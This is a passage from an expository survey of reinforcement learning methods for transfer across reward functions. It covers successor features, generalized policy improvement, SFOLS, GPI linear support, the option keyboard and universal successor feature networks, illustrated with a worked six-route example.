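
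### Covers for exploration

The absolute value is appropriate when the agent wants to limit errors. Suppose it does not know w, but can run the stored policies and measure their returns. It then chooses the estimate ŵ that reproduces these measurements. For any policy, the error in its predicted value is

(ŵ − w)·ψ = c₁(ŵ − w)·ψ₁ + … + c_d(ŵ − w)·ψ_d,

which is at most C·d times the largest measurement error. After measuring the returns of A and D to within 0.1, the agent can predict the value of B to within 0.8·0.1 + 0.56·0.1, or about 0.14, without ever taking that route.

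Researchers use a similar idea to explore environments with too many states to list. In a linear Markov decision process, the rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in d known features of the state and action. In *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Qiao and Wang (2022) ask how an agent should collect data before it knows the reward so that it can later find a policy within ε of optimal for any reward.

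At each time step, they measure how poorly the collected data cover a policy by E[φᵀΛ⁻¹φ], where φ is the feature vector the policy meets, E is the average over these vectors, and Λ is the average of φφᵀ under the policy that collected the data. This quantity is large if the policy often meets features that are rare in the data. They prove that collecting data with some mixture of policies keeps it at or below the feature dimension d for every policy, provided that some mixture reaches all feature directions.

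If we treat the totals of the six routes as feature vectors, the mixture that runs A and D equally often achieves this limit. Its Λ is diagonal, with entries 50 and 40.5. The number is exactly 2 for A and D, 1.90 for B and C, and lower for the other two routes.

Qiao and Wang need only one such mixture for each of the H time steps in an episode, and a number of episodes that grows like d²H⁵/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. To find the mixtures, they search a finite list of policies that includes a near-optimal one for every reward. The list may be enormous, because the logarithm of the number of exploration policies on it can grow like d²·log(1/ε). But the agent does not have to train these policies one by one. When the reward arrives, it uses the data it has already collected to estimate the value of each representative policy and picks the one with the highest estimate, as in the set-max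 policy.

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2023), in *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, construct a different kind of set, called a policy cover, which visits nearly every state at a given time step with probability proportional to the highest probability any policy can achieve. They build it greedily, one time step at a time, each time adding the policy that reaches the most uncovered states. In their problem, only k of the d features matter, and the agent does not know which. The number of episodes the agent needs is polynomial in k but grows only with the logarithm of d.

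If a mixture of the policies in a policy cover reaches every state with at least a fraction α of the highest possible probability, it also earns at least α times the optimum for any non-negative reward on the states at that time step. This is enough for exploration, because running more episodes can make up for a smaller α. The guarantee fails if rewards can be negative. Running A and D equally often collects half the highest possible total of each feature, but at w = (−1, 0) this mixture earns −5, while D alone earns 0.

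## Optimistic linear support with successor features (2022 to 2023)

Spanners and one-policy-per-feature sets stay small because they need not contain an optimal policy for every reward. In 2022, Alegre and colleagues showed how an agent can learn, by trial and error, a set that does contain one for every reward. Their algorithm, successor features optimistic linear support (SFOLS), joins two methods that had developed separately. Optimistic linear support picks the next weight vector to solve, and GPI combines the policies already stored.

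### Features as objectives

Researchers who study transfer between tasks and those who study several objectives at once describe the same situation in different words.

| Transfer between tasks | Multi-objective learning |
|---|---|
| feature vector φ | vector of rewards, one per objective |
| weights w of a new task | a user's preferences |
| successor features ψ | multi-objective value |
| set that solves every linear task | convex coverage set |

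Since ψ plays both roles, w·ψ is both a policy's value on task w and its value to a user with preferences w. A policy set therefore covers all tasks exactly when it covers all users.

The translation requires rewards to be linear in the features. Multi-objective researchers also consider users whose satisfaction is a non-linear function of the totals. Such a user may prefer an outcome that no linear weighting would select, so a convex coverage set may not be enough.

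Combining optimistic linear support with successor features helped both fields. Multi-objective researchers already had algorithms that end with a provably complete set of policies, but they then used only one stored policy at a time. Transfer researchers already had GPI, but their agents were usually given their training tasks and had no way to tell when they had trained on enough of them.

### What a complete set guarantees, and an incomplete one

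The main theorem is the earlier result about GPI. If the stored policies form a convex coverage set, GPI is optimal for every allowed w, because it is never worse than the best stored policy, which is already optimal for that w. The agent therefore needs no further training for a new w in the family.

For a set that is still incomplete, Alegre and colleagues reuse the bound on GPI's loss from *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, which grows with the distance from w to the nearest trained weight vector. If the set is also known to be an ε-coverage set, GPI's expected return from the start distribution is at most ε below optimal, so the smaller of the two bounds applies.

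On the six routes, the second limit is the tighter one for most weights. After three calls, optimistic linear support has found A, D and B and certifies that the gap is at most 1.19. With 10 as the length of the longest ψ, the distance bound is 20 times the distance to the nearest trained weight, so it falls below 1.19 only when w₁ is within about 0.04 of a trained value.

### What changes in the algorithm

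SFOLS keeps the outer loop of optimistic linear support, including its queue of corner weights and its optimistic bound, but uses reinforcement learning as the solver. Each run learns a policy for the chosen w and that policy's successor features ψ(s, a) for every state and action. The loop computes corner weights and priorities using only the average of these features over the start distribution, which is one vector per policy. The agent also keeps the full ψ(s, a) because GPI requires it.

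For each w, GPI over the partial set is at least as good as the best stored policy, so it can give a better result if training has to stop early. But the loop compares the optimistic bound with the best stored policy's value rather than GPI's, so it can keep training for weights where GPI is already optimal.

### Deep Sea Treasure

Alegre and colleagues report that SFOLS outperformed competing methods in discrete and continuous environments. Their comparison of SFOLS with random weights and the worst-case method in Deep Sea Treasure shows why those two fall behind. The coverage set there has ten policies, one per treasure.

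With two features and exact training, SFOLS needs at most 19 runs to find these ten policies and confirm that none is missing, by the earlier limit of 2n − 1 calls. An agent that trains on randomly drawn weights needs more on average, because it often draws weights from regions it has already solved, and it can't confirm that the set is complete. Even if all ten policies were equally likely, finding them all would take 10 · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 29 runs on average, and unequal regions raise that average. For the four routes that cover the simplex, random weights take 8.6 runs on average, while the optimistic loop finds them in four.

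The worst-case loop of Zahavy and colleagues fails for a different reason. When only time counts, the submarine's best policy is to take the nearest treasure. That policy does at least as well for every other weight on the simplex, because the treasure only adds to its value. The time-only task therefore has the lowest optimal value, and once the loop has solved it, no further policy can raise the worst case. Zahavy and colleagues designed their loop for the weight ball, so this comparison is weak evidence of how it performs there.

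### Four Room, Reacher and a stream of tasks

The code released by Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) includes a comparison with independent policies only for Four Room, a grid of connected rooms with objects to collect. Each independent policy collects one feature and avoids the others. The method defines only one policy per feature, so once these are trained it cannot improve further, even where GPI over them collects the objects in a bad order.

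Reacher is a simulated robotic arm with continuous states, so neural networks have to estimate the successor features. SFOLS outperformed the competing methods here too, but its guarantee of an exact coverage set no longer holds because it computes the corner weights from estimated successor features.

The researchers also tested a lifelong setting, in which tasks arrive one after another. Here, better performance on later tasks has to make up for the time the agent spends on weights of its own choosing. Once the set is complete, the agent can act optimally from the first step of each new task, whereas an agent that learns only from the tasks it receives has to keep training. The early training therefore becomes more worthwhile as the number of tasks grows.

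### Can the weights always come from the simplex?

Alegre and colleagues claim optimal behaviour for "any new linearly-expressible tasks", yet SFOLS searches only the simplex, which excludes every direction with a negative weight. In 2025, Alegre and colleagues restricted a later algorithm in the same way, again arguing that scaling a reward does not change the optimal policy. The original work on successor features allowed every weight vector in d dimensions, including those with negative entries, so the restriction excludes tasks that the successor feature framework was meant to handle.

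There is an important case in which the claim is nevertheless true. Suppose the features add up to the same constant c at every step. Then the entries of ψ add up to c/(1 − γ) for every policy, and adding a number b to every weight changes every policy's value by the same amount:

(w + b·(1, …, 1))·ψ = w·ψ + b·c/(1 − γ).

When the features always sum to 1, adding a constant to every weight does not change how policies rank, and neither does dividing the weights by a positive number. We can therefore move any weight vector onto the simplex by adding a constant that makes all the weights non-negative and then dividing by their sum. For example, (−1, 0, 2) becomes (0, 1, 3) and then (0, 1/4, 3/4). If all the weights are equal, every policy is optimal. The features always sum to 1 when there is one feature per state, and also in grids where each kind of object has its own feature and another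 feature marks the empty squares.

Shifting and rescaling the weights also rescales the regret. For a weight vector in the unit ball with d features, an ε guarantee on the simplex can grow to √(d(d − 1))·ε, which is about 9.5ε for ten features. If episodes can end, the argument works only if one feature stands for "the episode is over" and stays active forever. In Deep Sea Treasure, for example, reaching a treasure ends the episode, so without this feature a bonus on every step would reward the submarine for wandering around.

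In general, the features do not sum to a constant. For the six routes, they sum to 10, 13, 12, 9, 10 and 0. SFOLS finds A, B, C and D and correctly computes a gap of zero over the simplex, but no weight in the simplex would lead it to train a policy for F, the best route when both features are harmful.

GPI can hide this failure when the agent makes only one decision. In the six-route example, if the agent has tried all six actions, GPI will pick F even though no stored policy does. With two decisions, GPI can miss F. Suppose door 2 leads to D, and door 1 leads to a fork where the agent takes either B or F. On the simplex, the coverage set consists of one policy for B and one for D, and any policy trained on simplex weights takes B at the fork. At w = (−1, −1), GPI would choose F at the fork, but it values door 1 at −13 and door 2 at −9, so it takes door 2 and gets −9.

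Evaluating the optimistic bound at a weight outside the simplex can reveal the problem. The solver's results all concern non-negative weights, so they don't rule out a policy with totals (−t, −t), however large t is. The bound at w = (−1, −1) is therefore infinite.

### Two repairs

The simplest repair is to add a negated copy of each feature, as in the first section, so that the algorithm runs unchanged on a simplex with 2d entries. However, a direct implementation could waste an entire training run on a reward that is zero everywhere. Putting weight 1/2 on a feature and 1/2 on its negation produces this reward, and these weights form a corner weight because the best policy changes there. For the first feature of the routes, the optimistic bound at this point is 5 and the stored value is 0, so the algorithm could select it for training.

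The alternative keeps the original d features but starts from weights that enclose the origin, such as the d unit vectors together with (−1, …, −1), instead of the d corners of the simplex. Every w is then a non-negative combination of solved weights, so its optimistic bound is finite.

For the routes, the three starting weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) return A, D and F. Later calls find B and C and check the five directions in which the best route changes, for a total of ten calls, compared with seven on the simplex. The tolerance is again uneven because the triangle with these three corners extends to (−1, −1) in one direction but only to (−1/2, 0) in another. An ε guarantee inside the triangle therefore becomes 2ε at (−1, 0). With d features, the guarantee at that kind of weight is dε.

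Deep Sea Treasure could not have exposed the gap because neither of its features needs a negative weight. The first is treasure, which the agent should want more of, and the second is the step count, which the task's designers had already negated to −1 per step.

### Does SFOLS solve vertex discovery?

Alegre and colleagues' claim to have solved the vertex discovery problem passes the test that the more general claim failed. In that problem, each state has its own feature, which is exactly the case in which restricting rewards to the simplex misses no vertices. Every vertex is the only optimum for some reward, and that reward has an equivalent on the simplex.

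The final set may not be the smallest one that covers every reward. Several policies tie at a corner weight, and the solver may return one whose occupancy measure lies on an edge of the polytope instead of at a vertex. The set then contains a policy that no reward requires. Removing every successor feature vector that is never the only optimum leaves the minimal coverage set.

SFOLS solves vertex discovery in principle if the solver is exact and the result is pruned, but the number of states makes it practical only for very small environments. With 20 states there are 20 features, and the earlier bound on the number of corner weights grows like n¹⁰ with the number of policies n, which may be extremely large.

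### Training where GPI already sees a gain

Imperfect training can also make the optimistic bound too low. Suppose SFOLS has A and D and trains at w₁ = 9/19, but the run stops too soon and returns E, worth 5, instead of B, worth 6.42. The algorithm records 5 as the optimal value. E then ties with D at w₁ = 4/9 and with A at w₁ = 1/2, and the bound allows an improvement of only 0.25 at either point. With a tolerance of 0.5, the algorithm would stop and report a gap of 0.25, although the true shortfall at w₁ = 1/2 is 1.5.

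In *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, Alegre, Roijers and three colleagues replaced the bound in 2023. Their algorithm, GPI linear support, still considers only corner weights. With V_GPI(w) for the value of GPI over the stored policies, it picks the one with the largest

V_GPI(w) − highest w·ψ of any stored policy.

This difference is a gain the agent can certainly achieve, since the GPI policy already achieves it. The optimistic bound instead estimates the largest gain that might exist. In the routes example, after A, D and B, the optimistic bound allows a gain of 0.91 at w₁ = 5/7, where the actual gain is zero. If the agent knows the totals of all six actions, GPI correctly gives a gain of zero there and 0.67 at w₁ = 1/3.

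Under the new rule, each training run starts from the best stored policy for the chosen weight, and the algorithm marks a weight as finished only when the training procedure meets its stopping criterion. A partly trained policy can therefore join the set while its weight remains unfinished. If the procedure always ends with an optimal policy, the algorithm finds a coverage set in finitely many iterations, and if every finished run is within ε of optimal, the result is an ε-coverage set.

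The new priority is only a lower bound on the gain, so it cannot certify that a set is nearly complete. The algorithm therefore loses the running error estimate that made early stopping safe in optimistic linear support. The bound can also be zero where a large improvement exists. This happens if the better policy differs from all the stored ones at two decision points and the first change looks bad unless the agent also makes the second. The final set is still complete, because the algorithm eventually tries every corner weight whatever its priority, but it may try them in a poor order.

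The rule is also mismatched to an agent that will act by GPI. It favours weights at which GPI already beats the stored policies, and GPI may already be optimal at some of them. Training where GPI is optimal copies its behaviour into a single policy, which can improve later combinations but not the agent's performance at that weight.

### Choosing which experience to replay

The same comparison can determine what the agent should practise during a single training run. The researchers built on Dyna, in which the agent learns a model of its environment and updates its values on both real and simulated steps. Because the model predicts the vector of features instead of a single reward, it can be used for every w.

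They pick the states to simulate using the theorem that a policy π in the set is optimal for w exactly when GPI over the set cannot improve its value for any state and action. If GPI gains nothing on π, then choosing the action with the highest value under π gains nothing either, so π satisfies the equation that defines the optimal values. A gain from GPI at a state therefore shows that π can still be improved there.

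The exact value of GPI in every state would take another evaluation to compute, so they use a version that looks one step ahead. The priority of an experienced step from s to s′ with action a is

|w·φ + γ · max M(s′, a′) − Q_π(s, a)|,

where M(s′, a′) is the highest value of a′ in s′ under any stored policy, and the maximum is over a′. With a single stored policy, this is the error that standard prioritized replay already uses. With several, a step also gets a high priority when another stored policy knows a better continuation. They call the combination of both priorities GPI-prioritized Dyna.

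### How much experience it saves

In Deep Sea Treasure, each method had only 4,000 learning steps per iteration, too few to train every policy fully. All methods made the same number of simulated updates, so the new method differed only in which weights and states it trained on. SFOLS settled on a suboptimal set because, as in the routes example, it kept adding the best policies it could find in the time and then chose its next weights from their misleading totals. Results from a method that trains one network on randomly drawn weights varied widely between runs. GPI linear support quickly reduced the largest regret to near zero, and prioritizing experience as well made each iteration more productive.

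The methods ranked similarly in Minecart, a continuous-state environment where a cart mines two kinds of ore, sells them at its base and tries to save fuel. The researchers gave SFOLS and the random-weight method the same neural network architecture and settings as their own method. Both versions of the new method reached a largest regret near zero. The random-weight method was the slowest over the first ten iterations but ended slightly ahead of SFOLS on average value, which suggests that choosing weights in a bad order can be worse than choosing them at random.

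The third test used a one-legged robot that trades forward speed against jumping height. Neither comparison method from the other tests can handle the robot's continuous actions, so the researchers compared their method with an evolutionary method that trains six agents in parallel. Each agent collected 1.5 million steps, and the researchers said the evolutionary method used ten times as many interactions as theirs. Their method still reached a higher average value over 100 weight vectors. They could not report the largest regret because nobody knows the true coverage set for this robot.

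That last result is weaker evidence about the choice of weights than the other two. The new method reuses old experience and updates its networks 20 times for every real step, while the evolutionary method trains with an algorithm that discards its data after a few updates. Part of the tenfold saving probably comes from this difference. The comparison with SFOLS in Minecart is clearer evidence, though it covers only three features and nonnegative weights.

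## Smaller sets with a learned combination rule (2019 to 2025)

The goal of GPI linear support is still to store an optimal policy for every weight vector. An agent that combines its policies could need fewer of them, and a more flexible combination rule could reduce the number further. GPI uses the same weights in every state, while the option keyboard learns which weights to use in each state.

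### Different weights in different states

*The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021; first presented in 2019) compares stored policies to piano keys. A chord is a weight vector z, and the agent acts by GPI as if z were the task's weights. A second learner, called the player or meta-policy, chooses the chords. In the original version, GPI can also pick a special action that ends the chord, and the player then chooses the next one. Ordinary GPI is the special case in which the player always holds the chord z = w, where w is the task's own weights.

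In the earlier example with two forks, the agent can take B = (8, 5) at the first fork, or walk on and choose between A = (10, 0) and D = (0, 9). With one stored policy, which takes A, GPI chose B for the task w = (0, 1) and missed D. A meta-policy can reach D, the optimum, by using z = (1, 0) at the first fork, where walking on scores 10 and B scores 8, and then switching to z = (0, 1), where D scores 9 and A scores 0. No fixed weight vector on the simplex leads to D, because GPI walks on only when w₁ is at least 5/7 and then takes A. The option keyboard therefore needs one stored policy here, where GPI needed two.

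The meta-policy can also handle rewards outside the linear family. Suppose the agent chooses four times between one unit of protein and one unit of sugar, and only the first two units of each have any value. With fixed weights, the agent makes the same choice every time unless the two options tie. A meta-policy that sees how much the agent has eaten can change the weights after two choices and collect two units of each.

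Barreto and colleagues tested this idea in a grid world with two nutrients and three types of food. The agent's stock of each nutrient fell at every step, and a nutrient could become harmful once the agent had too much of it. They trained one policy per nutrient and let the player choose among eight chords with weights of −1, 0 or 1. When both nutrients could become harmful, a player limited to single keys did very poorly because both stored policies always picked up food. Adding any one chord with a negative weight improved the results considerably. If the agent can want, avoid or ignore each nutrient, ten nutrients give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 preferences, but the keyboard would still need only ten trained policies.

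### Which actions a keyboard can reach

The values of ψ(s, a) under the stored policies determine which actions a meta-policy can choose in a given state. Each action has one point ψ(s, a) per stored policy, and a chord z selects the action with the point furthest in the direction of z. The meta-policy can therefore choose an action only if one of that action's points lies on the boundary of the convex hull of all the points.

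With two actions and one stored policy, there are only two points. If they differ, one z selects the first and another selects the second, so the meta-policy can produce any deterministic behaviour. In the earlier tree of two-way forks, with ten forks per route, GPI needs 512 policies and the option keyboard needs one. One policy is enough only because the keyboard allows chords with negative weights.

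The test can fail when there are more actions. Suppose the agent can take A, B, C or F at the first fork or walk on to a second, which offers D = (0, 9) and E = (5, 5). We store one policy trained for equal weights, which takes B and would choose E at the second fork. Walking on and then following this policy gives totals of (5, 5), which lie inside the hull of A, B, C and F, so no chord makes the agent walk on. It therefore cannot reach D, even though D is the best route when w₁ is below 1/5.

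So the choice of stored policies still matters, and the original paper did not settle how to choose them. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) points out that the keyboard assumes a starting set of skills and that earlier results relied on handcrafted ones.

### Building the base

In 2025, Alegre and colleagues proposed an algorithm that constructs the stored set, which they call the Option Keyboard Basis (OKB). Their meta-policy chooses a new z at every step, without the termination action, and takes the task's weights w as an extra input, so one meta-policy serves all tasks. The algorithm works as follows:

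1. Train one base policy for an arbitrary task, such as equal weights.
2. Train the meta-policy on the corner weights of the set of feature totals that the keyboard currently produces. Recompute the totals and corner weights, and repeat until no new corner weights appear.
3. For each corner weight of the base policies' totals and of the keyboard's totals, check whether some meta-policy could produce an optimal policy from the current base. If all pass, stop.
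4. Otherwise, train a new base policy for one of the failed weights, remove any base policy that is no longer needed for any weight, and return to step 2.

Step 2 is a version of linear support that trains the meta-policy instead of a separate policy. Step 4 trains a policy in the original actions, but only when combining the existing policies is not enough.

On the six routes with the fork in front of D and E, the first base policy takes B. The meta-policy learns to produce A, B and C. At w = (0, 1) its best route is C, worth 8, but walking on and taking D is worth 9, so the check fails. The algorithm then trains a second policy, which walks on and takes D. Walking on now also has the totals (0, 9), which lie on the boundary of the hull, and the keyboard can produce all four routes needed for the simplex. The base has two policies, while the coverage set has four. GPI over the same two policies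 would also be optimal, so in this case the saving comes from combining policies, and the learned rule adds nothing.

### Two theorems and their conditions

The main theorem is that OKB returns a base no larger than the smallest convex coverage set, and a meta-policy that is optimal for every allowed weight vector. The proof assumes that every base policy is optimal for its training task, and that training finds an optimal meta-policy whenever one can be built from the base. By Cheng's theorem, a keyboard that is optimal at every corner weight of its own totals is optimal everywhere on the simplex.

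The size bound holds because the method removes unneeded policies, but it does not determine how much smaller the base will be. Alegre and colleagues note that the base may be as large as the coverage set when there are separate corridors, each the best choice for different weights. Whether this happens also depends on how many decisions the corridors contain. The six routes in their original form are six corridors with no choices inside them, and even GPI needed only one stored policy there.

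A second theorem covers some rewards that are not weighted sums of the features. The keyboard can represent the optimal policy for such a reward, using the same base, if the best action in every state is also the action of some policy that is optimal for an allowed weight vector. The choice between protein and sugar meets this condition, since each unit the agent takes is the right choice for some weights. A reward given only for taking route E does not, because E is not optimal for any weights, and no chord selects it when all six routes are available at once. Alegre and colleagues use a similar one-decision example to prove that even a full coverage set would not help with such rewards.

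The proof of the second theorem relies on reproducing the linear optima state by state, but a coverage set only guarantees feature totals from the start distribution. A nonlinear reward may lead the agent into states that none of the linear optima visit, where the algorithm has tested the keyboard only at the corner weights. The second theorem therefore needs a stronger form of coverage than the first provides.

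### Testing whether the base is sufficient

In step 3, the algorithm tests a weight vector using the advantage of an action. This is the value of taking the action once and then following the meta-policy, minus the value of following the meta-policy from the start. If the meta-policy has trained to convergence and some action still has a positive advantage, the base cannot express an optimal policy. If no action in any state has a positive advantage, the standard theory of policy improvement implies that the meta-policy is optimal.

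In the routes example, the advantage of walking on at w = (0, 1) is 9 − 8 = 1. This assumes that the meta-policy takes D at the second fork, but it cannot be trained there because no chord leads to that fork. If its value estimate for the fork is 5, as for route E, the advantage of walking on is estimated as 5 − 8 = −3. The algorithm can then detect the problem only by testing D at the second fork, where the advantage is 9 − 5 = 4.

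In practice, Alegre and colleagues do not test every state. They sample steps from the experience collected while training the base policies, which includes exploration beyond what the keyboard can reach. For each step they estimate the advantage as

w·φ + γ w·ψ(s′) − w·ψ(s),

where ψ(s) and ψ(s′) are the meta-policy's estimated feature totals from the current and next state. They average the positive values for each candidate weight vector and train the next base policy where this average is highest.

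The score can raise a false alarm, which wastes one round of training and may add an unneeded policy. Randomness alone can cause this. If the optimal action earns 0 or 2 with equal probability, the sampled advantages are −1 and 1, and the average of the positive ones is 1 even though nothing can be improved. In a random environment, the algorithm therefore needs a threshold, or it may never stop by itself. The score can also miss a failure, which is more serious because the search then ends too early. In the routes example, the agent would lose 1 at w = (0, 1) and the result would not show it, whereas optimistic linear support reports an upper limit on the remaining loss.

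### Experiments with up to eight features

Alegre and colleagues compared OKB with SFOLS and with a variant of OKB that trains its base policies on random weights. All three methods had the same number of environment steps per iteration, but OKB used half of them on the meta-policy, so its base policies had half as much training as those of SFOLS. The table gives these budgets and the outcomes over 15 random seeds.

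| Environment | Features | Steps per iteration | Outcome for OKB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecart | 3 | 25,000 | near-optimal with two or three base policies |
| Highway driving | 3 | 100,000 | ahead of SFOLS and of random weights |
| Robot arm moving a block | 2, 4, 6 or 8 | 50,000 | lead over SFOLS grows with the number of features |
| Item collection, nonlinear reward | 2 | 50,000 | learns the task faster than a base with one policy per feature |

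They plot the margins as normalized return, scaling each task between the lowest and highest returns observed. The curves show which method is ahead and after how many base policies, but not how much value an agent would lose compared with a true optimum.

The robot arm experiments give the clearest evidence on the effect of the number of features. Each feature is the negative distance between the block and one target location. With two targets, the best final position is the target with the larger weight. With three or more, it can lie between the targets and shift as the weights change, so a coverage set needs many more policies. A meta-policy can steer the block to such a position by switching between policies for different targets, which probably explains much of its growing lead over SFOLS.

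Some of the lead may instead come from errors in value estimates. SFOLS uses GPI, which tends to select overestimated values, while the meta-policy learns from what actually happens and can correct for such errors. The experiments do not separate this effect from that of the keyboard's greater flexibility.

The variant with random weights caught up with OKB as the number of features grew. Alegre and colleagues attribute this to chords with more entries, which let the keyboard express more behaviours from any set of base policies. With many features, the learned rule seems to matter more than choosing the training weights carefully. In the highway environment, which has only three features, choosing them carefully still made a clear difference.

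In the nonlinear task, an agent on a 10 × 10 grid had to collect all items of one type before touching the other. OKB and the independent policies of *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* both solved it, while a network that learned directly over the original actions failed. Learning was faster with one basis than with the other, but this is not a difference in what the bases can express, since both allowed a solution.

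A driving example shows why the meta-policy can be easier to train than a new policy. The task was to drive fast and keep to the rightmost lane. That lane was occupied for the first ten steps, so the agent sped up using one base policy. It then used another to move right, and switched back to the first policy at step 20. During the first ten steps the chord hardly changed, although the actions alternated between steering, accelerating and doing nothing.

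### What the meta-policy costs

OKB reduces the number of base policies, but the meta-policy still has to produce every behaviour in the coverage set, and the algorithm has to train it at that set's corner weights. On the six routes, the base shrinks from four policies to two, but the full set still has five corner weights. A smaller base does not reduce the number of corner weights, which is the larger problem when there are many features. Alegre and colleagues stopped step 2 after five rounds in their experiments because running it until no new corner weights appeared could take many rounds.

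The tradeoff is worst in the tree of two-way forks. One stored policy is enough, but for every task the meta-policy has to learn whether to go left or right at each fork, which is the original problem with the two actions renamed as chords. The smaller set helps only if good behaviour for a new task needs few changes of chord, as in the driving example. Barreto and colleagues saw a milder form of this tradeoff with a simulated four-legged robot that walked to moving targets. The more directions the player could choose from, the longer it took to learn, but the better it performed in the end.

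In principle, a meta-policy is never worse than GPI, since it can always output the task's own weights. Chandrasekar and Machado (2026), in *The Laplacian Keyboard*, show that training does not always achieve this. They learned the features from data without rewards, trained one network to produce a policy for any weights on them, and then trained a meta-policy for 200,000 steps on each task to choose new weights every five steps. With 50 features, the meta-policy improved on the best fixed weights by an average of 72% for a simulated walker and 26% for a four-legged robot, but showed no average improvement for a cheetah. On the cheetah's backward walk, it was 20% worse. They mainly blame the fixed five-step interval.

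With a single feature, the agent could only switch between two policies, one for each sign of the weight. Switching still raised the score by more than 300% on every walker and cheetah task, although the starting scores were low. Averaged over the four cheetah tasks, the agent collected 0.6 times as much return during training as an agent that learned from scratch. A very small set of stored policies can therefore leave so much to the meta-policy that the set no longer saves training.

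### Approximation and the simplex

With neural networks, neither assumption of the main theorem holds exactly. As with GPI linear support, near-optimal training can still give an ε-coverage set. The limit on the base size still nominally applies because the algorithm removes redundant policies, though it identifies them using estimated totals.

The claim that the keyboard tolerates errors in the successor features is more defensible. Errors weaken GPI's guarantee, but the meta-policy only has to find a chord that ranks the right action first. If the agent at the two forks estimated the totals for walking on as (9, 1) instead of (10, 0), the chord (1, 0) would still make it walk on, because walking on would score 9 and B would score 8. The agent can therefore behave optimally with inaccurate successor features if the meta-policy learns well.

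The tasks still come from the simplex, which leaves out rewards that penalize a feature, even though the chords may have negative entries. In the earlier example with two doors, OKB needs one base policy, which takes door 1 and then B. For the task (−1, −1), GPI still takes door 2. A meta-policy could instead reach F, which lies behind door 1 and is worth 0, by using the chord (1, 0) at the doors and (−1, −1) at the fork. But OKB has never trained the meta-policy on a task with negative weights, so it would need further training to find these chords after the reward is known.

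## One network in place of a list of policies (2018 to 2026)

The option keyboard uses one meta-policy for all tasks by giving it the task's weights as an extra input. In the same way, a single neural network that takes the weights as input can replace the finite list of stored policies and give the agent a policy for any weights. Constrained GPI corrected the estimates of such a network but did not address how to train it or how well it covers the reward family.

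### Separating the task from the policy

*Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) introduced these networks. In earlier work, a network learned Q(s, a, w), the value of action a for task w if the agent then acts optimally for w, so the same weights identified both the task and the policy. Borsa and colleagues used separate weights for each. Their network outputs ψ(s, a, z), the successor features of the policy that is optimal for weights z, and the value of that policy on any task w is w·ψ(s, a, z).

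GPI can then take its base policies from any list of weight vectors z. If the list contains only w, the agent relies on the network's generalization to new weights. If it contains the training weights, the agent applies ordinary GPI to the policies it has trained. The bound on GPI's loss depends on the distance from w to the nearest z on the list and on the network's largest error in ψ over the list. Adding w to the list reduces the distance to zero, but the error may be large if the network has never trained near w.

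In one example, a traveller can go straight to a café with features (1, 0) for coffee and food, or to a restaurant with features (0, 1). She can also look around first, which reduces each feature by a small amount ε but gives her five more places to choose from. These offer mixtures of coffee and food, with feature vectors of length 1. If we store only the policies for (1, 0) and (0, 1), GPI never looks around, because neither policy would use the extra places afterwards. For the weights (0.71, 0.71), its return is 0.71, while looking around and choosing the middle place would give 1 − 1.41ε. The network collected experience only on the two single-feature tasks but trained on randomly drawn z, and it quickly came close to the optimum on 50 test tasks.

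In a larger test, an agent moved through a 3D room that it saw only as images and collected four types of object. It trained on four tasks, each rewarding one type, and then faced unseen tasks, some with negative weights. GPI over the four training weights usually did better than querying the network at w alone. Adding w to those four sometimes made the agent worse, especially when some weights were negative. During training, z had stayed close to the four training weights, with a standard deviation of 0.1. When Borsa and colleagues raised the standard deviation to 0.5, querying the network at w alone nearly matched GPI, although that result is an average of only three runs.

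### The training loop and its guarantee

Each update consists of these steps:

1. Draw a step from the agent's experience, with state s, action a, features φ and next state s′.
2. Draw a weight vector z.
3. Find the action a′ with the highest z·ψ(s′, a′, z).
4. Move ψ(s, a, z) slightly towards φ + γψ(s′, a′, z).

These steps don't use a reward, so one transition can train the policies for many different z. Given a task's weights w, the agent sets z = w and, in each state s, takes the action a with the highest w·ψ(s, a, w).

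Suppose the loop has converged exactly, so that ψ(s, a, z) = E[φ + γψ(s′, a′, z)] for every state, action and z. Taking the dot product of both sides with z, and writing Q_z for z·ψ(s, a, z), gives

Q_z(s, a) = E[z·φ + γ max Q_z(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over a′. This is the equation that defines the optimal values for the reward z·φ, and it has only one solution. The policy for z is therefore optimal for that reward from every state. Since this holds for every z, the network covers every reward in the span of the features, including those with negative weights. A convex coverage set promises less, because it covers the rewards only from the given start distribution.

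The exact solution still contains a finite coverage set. If an action leads to the place where the six routes begin, its feature totals take only five different values as z varies. At w₁ = 5/7, they jump from B's totals, (8, 5), to A's, (10, 0). A neural network tends to smooth this jump and might output the average, (9, 2.5). At this corner weight, A, B and their average are all worth 7.14, so the smoothing does no harm. The error grows only gradually as w₁ moves away from 5/7. At w₁ = 0.75, for example, the average is worth 7.38 and A is worth 7.5.

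If the two sides of the equation differ by at most e for every state, action and z, the estimated values are within e/(1 − γ) of both the optimal values and the true values of the agent's policy. The agent therefore loses at most 2e/(1 − γ) on any reward in the family. With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the network would be an ε-coverage set with ε = 1. But e is the largest error over all states, actions and weights, and training measures the error only on the steps and weights it samples.

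### Learning the features as well

Borsa and colleagues assumed that the agent knows its features. Later methods, such as *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) and *APS* (2021), learn them from experience without rewards by encouraging diverse behaviour. APS uses the mutual information between the states the agent visits and the weight vector it follows, much like the skill-learning methods that find some vertices of the state polytope.

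Touati and Ollivier introduced the widely used forward-backward method in 2021. It starts from the successor measure M(s⁺ | s, a), the discounted number of visits to each future state s⁺ after the agent takes a in s. Summing M(s⁺ | s, a)·r(s⁺) over all future states gives the action's value for any reward r, but M is too large to store. The method therefore approximates it by

M(s⁺ | s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺)·ρ(s⁺),

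where F and B are networks that output d numbers each and ρ(s⁺) is the frequency of s⁺ in the data. The value for r is then F(s, a, z)·E[B(s⁺) r(s⁺)], with the average over the data. If the agent sets z to that average, it can act by choosing the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. It needs a sample of states with their rewards to compute z, but no further training.

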